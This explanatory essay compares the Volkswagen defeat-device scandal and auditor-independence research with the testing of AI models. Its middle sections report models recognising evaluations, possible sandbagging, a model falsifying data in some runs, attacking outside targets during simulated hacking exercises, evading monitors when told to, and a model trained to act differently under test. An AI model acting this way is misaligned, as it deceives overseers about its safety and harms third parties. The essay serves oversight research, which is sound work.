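Europe did not lack evidence. The European Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Nor was American approval testing more independent. US carmakers ran their own tests without even an outside witness, and regulators had approved Volkswagen's cars for several years before the university measured them. American regulators had an advantage because they could retest cars, demand explanations and stop sales:

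| | Europe before 2015 | United States | Europe after the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the approval test | Technical service, usually in the carmaker's laboratory | Carmaker, without an outside witness | Technical service, under closer supervision |
| Who checks the result | National authority reviews the paperwork | Regulators repeat about 15% of tests | National authority, subject to review by the Commission |
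| Who tests cars in use | Mainly the carmaker | Carmaker and regulators | Carmaker, national authorities and the Commission |
| What carmakers must disclose about emission software | No clear procedure | Every control that affects emissions, with reasons | All emission strategies, since May 2016 |
| Largest fine | Left to each country | $37,500 per car as of 2016 | €30,000 per car from the Commission |

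A carmaker that did not disclose a control broke the law even if it could argue that the control was legitimate. Volkswagen at first denied that the software in its 3.0-litre American engines was a defeat device, but acknowledged that it had not given the required notification.

Volkswagen was also easier to single out in America. When European governments retested diesel cars after the scandal, almost all the cars significantly exceeded the NOx limits on the road, sometimes by a factor of more than ten, so a Volkswagen with high emissions looked much like its competitors. In the American tests, the BMW, also a diesel, had emitted far less NOx than the Volkswagens.

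The penalties differed just as much. In the US, Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty. As of February 2019, no EU country had penalised a carmaker for breaking the type-approval rules, according to the European Court of Auditors. Germany fined Volkswagen €1 billion and its subsidiary Audi €800 million, but for failures of supervision and the unfair economic advantages the companies had gained.

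### How Europe repaired the test

The EU's most important change was to test new models on public roads with portable equipment. This real-driving emissions test includes urban, rural and motorway driving. A car has to stay under the NOx limit over both the whole trip and the urban part, so low emissions on the motorway can't make up for high emissions in a city.

The EU phased in the limit with a conformity factor, a number that multiplies the laboratory limit to give the limit on the road. For diesel cars, the laboratory limit is now 80 mg/km. The first factor was 2.1, so the road limit was

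80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

For new models from January 2020, the factor fell to 1.43, or 114.4 mg/km. A car that emitted 110 mg/km on the road would have passed, even though it was 37.5% over the laboratory limit. The 1.43 factor was meant to allow for the lower accuracy of portable equipment. The earlier factor was much more generous and gave carmakers time to adapt. The Commission had originally proposed 128 mg/km for this period. In 2023, the EU cut the factor for new models to 1.10, or 88 mg/km.

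For laboratory testing, the EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The new test lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres, includes faster and more varied driving, and accounts for optional equipment that adds to a car's emissions. Carmakers still know the cycle in advance, so the road test protects better against another defeat device.

The EU also now requires authorities to test cars already in use, which makes it riskier to sell a car that is clean only when new or specially prepared. Authorities can also test cars outside the official conditions to look for undeclared changes in the emission controls. Each country must keep this market surveillance separate from approving vehicles.

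The minimum number of checks is small, however. A country must test one vehicle for every 40,000 it registers, and at least five a year, but only a fifth of these tests have to cover exhaust emissions. The Netherlands, which registered about 455,000 light vehicles in 2016, would have had to test about 11 vehicles, three of them for exhaust emissions.

The Commission can make up for some of this. Its research centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, compared with an average of about 40 in the US between 2009 and 2013. The Commission can also suspend or withdraw a national approval, order a recall, and fine a carmaker if no national authority has already done so. A carmaker can therefore no longer rely on a lenient national authority's decision being final.

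Outside groups with a legitimate interest in safety or the environment can test cars as well. The portable equipment alone costs around €80,000, but cheaper roadside sensors can pick out cars that need a proper test.

### The gap between test and road

The road test greatly reduced NOx emissions from diesel cars. By November 2018, 463 diesel models on the German market met the 168 mg/km limit. Diesel cars from the two previous generations of standards had averaged about 800 and 450 mg/km on the road, against laboratory limits of 180 and 80. The reduction came mainly from better exhaust treatment, which carmakers needed to pass the road test.

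Motoring clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland tested nine older cars that had been recalled and repaired, using a laboratory version of motorway driving. They found that the repairs had cut NOx emissions by an average of only 25%, and that the cars still emitted about 590 mg/km.

Carmakers can tailor their cars to the road test too. It doesn't cover temperatures below −7°C or aggressive driving, so a car could pass and still emit much more in those conditions. For this reason, environmental groups have asked regulators to test outside the official test conditions. But traffic varies too much for a carmaker to prepare for every second of the drive, which it could do with the NEDC.

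The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions is still large, because the road test does not limit CO2. In 2024, the European Commission published the first results from fuel meters built into new cars. Petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel on the road than in the WLTP laboratory test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official CO2 figure. This gap did not require a defeat device, because it arose mostly from drivers charging their cars less often than the test assumed.

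Carmakers sometimes had a reason to score badly on the test. The EU planned to set later CO2 targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, so a high figure in 2021 would make the later targets easier to meet. In 2018, the Commission found that the CO2 values carmakers had declared for 114 vehicles were on average 4.5% higher, and up to 15% higher, than the values measured in the WLTP. It responded by basing the starting point on measured values, but this would not help if a carmaker made the car itself perform worse in the test.

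### AI models that recognise tests

An AI system can also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Apollo was checking GPT-5.5 for this in the test where 52% of samples showed signs of evaluation awareness, against 0% in the comparison. Apollo had given the model a reason to score below 50%, but according to OpenAI it still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. In some samples, the model's reasoning described the exercise as a test for sandbagging or deception, so it may have answered correctly because it had recognised the test.

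Measured rates of test awareness have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's finding that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because its test awareness was high and the testing period was short.

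Other developers' models have the same problem. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its publications and assessments, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because the model had recognised the tests too often for Apollo to rely on the results. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

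A model can also misjudge what a test is for, as GPT-5.6 Sol did completely in about 70% of samples in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, according to OpenAI. In another, an incentive to answer incorrectly did not reduce its accuracy. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated on tasks, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying because it could have learned to avoid detection.

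These figures count what models write in their reasoning, so they depend on how openly a model reasons. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured models' ability to recognise tests more directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model.

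The researchers scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Even a model with an AUC of 0.89 detects tests far less reliably than Volkswagen's software did. If the ratings for tests and real conversations follow two normal curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 95% of tests will also mistake about 46% of real conversations for tests. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would therefore behave well in nearly half of its real conversations, and it would miss one test in 20.

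However, the 0.89 is an average over many kinds of test, and a model may recognise a particular suite much more easily. The score also measures what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

### How much a recognised test is worth

The rule of three puts an upper limit on a product's failure rate after n tests without a failure, but only if the product behaves in the tests as it does in real use. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and fails to recognise a share u of them. Only those nu tests can reveal a failure, so the upper limit becomes

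p = 3 / (n × u)

For a suite of 1,000 items with no failures, this gives:

| Share of tests the model does not recognise (u) | Upper limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 0% | None |

Volkswagen's cars recognised the official laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), almost every time. A tester could have repeated it a thousand times without seeing the emissions that the cars produced on the road. Nobody knows how often an AI model recognises a test. A tester can count the samples in which the model mentions being tested, but the model may also recognise tests without mentioning it.

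The formula describes the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as usual. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signals for evaluation awareness changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that statements about being tested had little effect on what reasoning models did.

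These findings may be compatible, because a model's statements can differ from its internal representations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can study. They built a simple detector from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model was told in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the detector distinguished test questions from real chats better than chance in at least one layer.

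At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions gave no sign of test awareness. The correlation between the internal signal of awareness and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19. An evaluator who discards only the samples that mention a test may therefore keep many in which the model recognised one.

### Awareness that nobody programmed

Volkswagen's engineers chose the temperatures and the speed corridor that would identify a test. In AI models, evaluation awareness can arise without anyone designing it. Heidari and colleagues found that two base models, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, already distinguished internally between tests and real use. The distinction became clearer after developers trained the models on example answers. This is consistent with a model learning from its training text what exam questions and ordinary requests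 look like. The study's detector may partly have picked up that difference in style, since the real chats and the test questions differed in more than their purpose.

A developer could still build something close to a defeat device on purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Training a model on examples that resemble a known safety test could have a similar effect, even if the developer only meant to make the model safer.

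The rules that helped American regulators are less useful for AI. A carmaker can list every control that affects emissions, but an AI developer doesn't know all the cues that its model has learned to associate with tests, so it can't list them. The developer can disclose whether it trained the model on material that resembles the tests, and what it found when it checked the model for evaluation awareness. A regulator could penalise the developer for hiding these facts, but it would be unfair to treat the awareness itself as proof of fraud.

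Recognising a test can also make an AI model look worse than it is. Volkswagen's test mode always lowered NOx, but a model that takes a situation for a simulation may be careless because it believes nobody can get hurt. UK AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, sometimes by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, but UK AISI could not yet tell how far this influenced its actions.

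### Realistic tests and checks during use

The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one. Another model simulated any tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far below the rates in Apollo's tests, although the two sets of tests used different methods.

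The simulation was still imperfect. The rate in the original conversations was only 0.76%, though these came from a mix of other models. A judge model asked to pick the real conversation from each pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. This makes it better evidence of improvement than a low score on a test that the model recognises. But OpenAI notes that its staff's work differs from what customers do, so the rates may be different for other uses.

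Just as California's regulators changed the driving cycle, testers can also give a model the same task in several forms, some with obvious signs of a test and some without, and see whether its behaviour changes. A large difference would be a warning even if each result looked acceptable on its own. Testers with access to a model's internal workings can adjust its internal signals. When Hua and colleagues did this to a model they had trained, it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Strong adjustments can damage a model's answers, as in some of Heidari and colleagues' experiments, so testers need to check that the model still works normally.

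Checks during real use avoid the problem of imitation. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools. This is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road, but OpenAI owns the equipment and judges the results. The monitoring also relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI found revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. When told to evade the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

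Even better tests will leave some uncertainty, and regulators have to decide who bears it. Europe's conformity factors raised the emissions limit, which favoured carmakers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places the burden on developers instead. According to Apollo Research (2026), it requires them to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging.

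An outside body would need a lot of real or realistic traffic to check a developer's claims about rare misbehaviour. At Astra's rate of 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tasks would probably see none, and would need about 4,800 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Outsiders can buy ordinary access and send requests that look like any other customer's, but only the developer has large numbers of real conversations. A regulator with powers like the European Commission's could require the developer to replay a random sample of these, with personal details removed, and have someone else judge the results.

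## Who chooses and pays the tester

If a regulator requires a developer to hand over conversations for someone else to judge, somebody still has to choose and pay the judge. Under Common Criteria and in European type approval, the company under test chose and paid the tester. Critics suspected that this made testers lenient, but their evidence was mostly testimony. An experiment with pollution auditors in India offers better evidence, because researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories and not at others.

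### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off any that filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

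Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

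The researchers and the regulator took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and changed the system for a random half of them in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
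3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each reading with the college's reading of the same pollutant:

d = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings

They averaged d over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

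### False reports and pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the factories still under the old system. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met it, and that 73% had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

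If auditors made up safe-looking numbers, that would explain both why their readings clustered just below the limit and why they found fewer very clean factories than the colleges did. A factory could also have cleaned up for the auditor's visit, since the two arranged the date in advance. An honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than the college found later, but this would not explain either pattern.

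False reports of compliance were about 80% less common at the factories with the new system, where they made up roughly 5% of readings. This was not simply because better auditors had joined the scheme. Duflo and colleagues looked at 15 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year, and found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories that had not chosen it.

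The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

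The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. These factories were also the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate testing of AI models may likewise change little unless a bad result has consequences for the developer.

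### What the experiment could not separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few factories to test each change separately. Copying only the central payment, for example, may not produce the same results.

Auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the factories in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while reported pollution under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

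They also argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. Repeat checks alone would do little if factories could still hire the most lenient auditors. Assigning auditors at random would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Rotating auditors every year could also be wasteful when testers need a long time to learn a client's systems, as they do with a company's accounts and probably with a frontier AI model.

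### Car inspections in New York

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, raised the pass rate by less than the one before. New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition, while competition had less effect on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

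The price of the test was fixed, so garages could not compete for customers on price. But a passing result brought in repairs and servicing worth thousands of dollars a year. Setting the tester's fee in advance therefore doesn't make the tester independent if the client can offer other business.

Bennett and colleagues could not assign competitors to garages at random, and cars in crowded areas may differ from cars elsewhere. Comparing two kinds of test helped them rule this out. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can cheat by testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's. From 2004, garages tested newer cars by reading the car's diagnostic computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain by differences in the cars alone.

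AI red teaming gives a tester at least as much room to be lenient as a tailpipe test does. The tester can spend fewer hours, try weaker attacks or score a borderline reply as harmless, and a reader of the report may not notice. The New York results also suggest that adding more evaluators won't necessarily improve AI testing. If developers choose among them, a new evaluator with no clients has the strongest reason to go easy on a developer.

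### When leniency pays

A tester's incentive can be written as a simple inequality. Let V be the value to the tester of future dealings with the client, and r the amount by which a lenient report raises the chance of keeping them. Let q be the chance that someone repeats the test, d the chance that the repeat exposes the leniency, and L what the tester then loses. A purely self-interested tester gains from leniency when

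r × V > q × d × L

Suppose future contracts are worth $1 million to a tester and a lenient report raises the chance of winning them by 30 percentage points, for an expected gain of $300,000. If someone repeats one test in five and half of those repeats would expose the tester, the chance of exposure is 10%. The tester would then be worse off on average only if exposure cost more than $3 million.

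Gujarat's old rules already made L large, because an auditor could lose its licence, but q was close to zero. Random assignment brought r close to zero, and the colleges' visits raised q. With the accuracy bonus, an auditor could lose money by reporting falsely even if it kept its licence.

Testers don't need to make this calculation consciously. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing the incentives in Gujarat had a substantial effect.

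For AI evaluators, V includes more than fees. An evaluator that wants to test the next model before release needs the developer to invite it back, and its staff may hope for jobs at the developer. Random assignment would make the evaluator less dependent on being invited back, provided the developer had to give access to whichever evaluator it was assigned. It wouldn't stop a developer from hiring the evaluator's staff.

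A lenient AI evaluator is also harder to expose. Two laboratories that measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but one competent red team may find a jailbreak that another misses. A fair repeat test would give both teams the same access, working hours and computing budget, and keep the first team's findings from the second. Even then, one discrepancy would be weak evidence of leniency. Repeatedly missing serious failures that others found would be stronger evidence, but with only a few major assessments a year, such a pattern could take a long time to emerge, especially if only 20% of tests were repeated, as in Gujarat. Given the stakes, a regulator could reasonably order a second test of every frontier model.

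### Fees, free computing and donations

Some evaluators charge developers for testing. Others accept free computing or rely on donations. Transluce is a nonprofit and one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers that year, and as of November 2026 it had not carried out a paid evaluation.

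A donation from an employee is not a donation from the employer. Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control, and it holds no shares in AI developers. But a donor who owns shares in Anthropic could lose money if Transluce published something that reduced the company's value, and Transluce would find it hard to replace a third of its revenue. There is no evidence that this has influenced its findings. Because Transluce publishes the percentages, readers can at least take them into account.

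The figures don't capture every financial tie of this kind. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift. A donation from someone who had left Anthropic the month before and still owned many shares would not count toward the 32%.

Transluce's policy also allows it to charge developers if both sides disclose that the evaluation was paid for, and to accept computing credits if it discloses them in the research that uses them. Credits can make a test stricter, since models in UK AISI's hacking exercises did better with a larger token budget. But an evaluator that will need more credits to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

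### A common fund for assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into one fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At that rate, a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

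The proposal deals with several of the problems seen in Gujarat. No company could reward a lenient assessor with another contract, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. The fund would define who qualifies as an independent assessor and which methods assessors can use. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and the fund's rules should include sanctions against companies that retaliate.

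But the companies could still influence the fund together. They would supply most of its money, and the proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, their own association, should start it. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked an assessor could threaten to leave. A legal duty to pay would remove that threat. The fund would also need the power to secure access, because assessors can do little without it.

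Koivula and Tlaie mention the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the work, but they don't propose random repeat tests like the colleges'. Adding them would bring the fund closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. The fund could reserve part of its budget for a second team and, once the first reports are in, choose which assessments that team repeats.

The Federation of American Scientists published a similar proposal in September 2026, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which would combine funding with accreditation. According to its summary, AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. This is overstated, because UK AISI writes and runs its own tests and FAR.AI has published its own ranking of safeguards. The description is more accurate for tests that require a company's confidential information.

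### Four levels of assurance

Independence is only one reason to trust an assessment. The assessor must also be able to check what the company says. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor could verify:

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | Starting point for all frontier developers; equal to the best current practice |
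| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions on trust across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

With these labels, a developer could not present a short test of its public chatbot as an examination of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. This would avoid the problem with the Windows certificates, which applied only to a version that customers should already have patched.

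The levels don't show whether an auditor depends on the company. An auditor could examine everything needed for AAL-2 and still soften its conclusions to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose separate rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies for payment, but their main recommendations don't commit to one.

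Someone also has to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That threat would deter auditors more if the nonprofit also repeated some audits, since Gujarat's power to strike off auditors had not kept them honest. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit from greater demand for audits.

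Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a loophole in a White House agreement on AI. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it stands to gain if governments require accreditation.

### What AEF-1 requires

Until such a body exists, evaluators are setting their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published its standard AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Three of the standard's clauses deal with independence.

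Under Clause 2.2, the company whose system is under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A developer's subsidiary would therefore fail this requirement, even if it disclosed the relationship.

Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce wrote its policy to meet this clause. The policy requires staff to report potential conflicts and bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant.

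Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including a competitor's shares in the evaluator and whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator can comply by disclosing a conflict and continuing the work.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, adds stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should refuse any payment that depends on its findings. The limit on other business would address the equivalent of the New York garages' repair work. But the payment rule would still allow a flat fee for one evaluation, even if both sides know that a harsh report would make another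 contract unlikely.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI safety. As examples of shared staff, he names a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, who had advised OpenAI and managed AI grants at a charity. These ties reflect a small field and are not evidence that anyone softened a report, but they do make it harder for members to criticise each other's work or a shared donor.

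People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December 2026, identifies several gaps in the standard.

The most serious concerns employment. The checklist for clause 2.4 asks whether staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a competitor. It doesn't ask about a job they have just left, recent consulting or an offer they are considering. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier interests, and *PNAS*, for example, looks back 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

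- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's assessment of the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

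The first case shows that the question is inadequate even when answered correctly. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures section for the assessment, so METR appears to have revealed the job talks without being specifically asked about them. Clause 2.4's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts seems to cover all three cases, but a specific question would make it harder to overlook a conflict or privately decide that it isn't relevant.

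The cases also call for different remedies. Someone hoping for a job at Anthropic has a reason to please it and should not work on the assessment. A former OpenAI employee may be loyal to old colleagues or hold a grudge, but may also know where to look for problems. For the former employee, disclosure and a second reviewer might be enough, unless that person still owns OpenAI shares. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would be simpler to enforce, but evaluators would lose some expertise while people waited.

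Another gap is that clause 2.2 mentions only the company under test, so a competitor could control the evaluator as long as it disclosed any shares. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's influence would be more likely to make an assessment of OpenAI too harsh than too lenient. The Forum's later letter is stricter because it rules out ownership by any frontier AI company, but it would probably still allow a minority investment.

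Guideline panels at the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panellist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. A panellist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let someone with a tie to a competitor explain a technical problem but not decide how serious it is.

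Bak-Coleman's other objections concern relatives, donors and future access. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The example is far-fetched, but a donor could plausibly hold undisclosed shares in an AI company, since an evaluator may never ask what its donors own.

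Every evaluator that needs a developer's permission has a conflict of interest, because it depends on that developer for future access. Since all such evaluators share this conflict, disclosing it doesn't help readers tell a reliable one from an unreliable one. A better checklist can't remove the conflict either. Only someone who can require the developer to admit an evaluator it didn't choose can do that.

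### The role of governments

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the designation, registration and independence of AI auditors. Registration can keep out unqualified firms, and the state can revoke it if a firm is dishonest. But auditors certified by Gujarat's regulator still reported falsely while the factories could choose and pay them. A state could make registration more effective by assigning auditors from its register, or at least by repeating some of their tests.

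The EU's AI Office has also considered the question. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

Government rules can also entrench a weak assessment system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It could protect a company by letting it use a narrow, friendly assessment to answer regulators or people who say its product harmed them.

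The centre's concern about neglected harms applies even to an honest evaluator. Developers pay for tests of the risks they have decided to manage, and donors fund tests of the risks that worry them. Bak-Coleman says much of the money behind the Forum's members is nominally aimed at existential risks, though he makes an exception for one member, the Center for Democracy and Technology. Evaluators funded this way may test thoroughly for help with weapons but spend little time on discrimination or invasions of privacy. A public body or a pooled fund could set aside money to test for harms that neither developers nor donors have chosen to study.

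## What independent evaluators of AI may see and publish

Even an evaluator with no ties to an AI developer will learn little if it can only use the public product. It can attack the safeguards and publish the results without asking permission, but it can't find out what the model would do with the safeguards removed, how it behaved during training, or whether the developer followed its own safety rules. Only the developer can provide the access needed to learn these things, and it usually wants some control over what the evaluator publishes.

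Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three weaknesses of such tests. A misaligned model could do damage while the company is using it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that testing the finished model could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument.

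### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access opens the internal workings completely and lets the evaluator alter them. An evaluator may also get company records:

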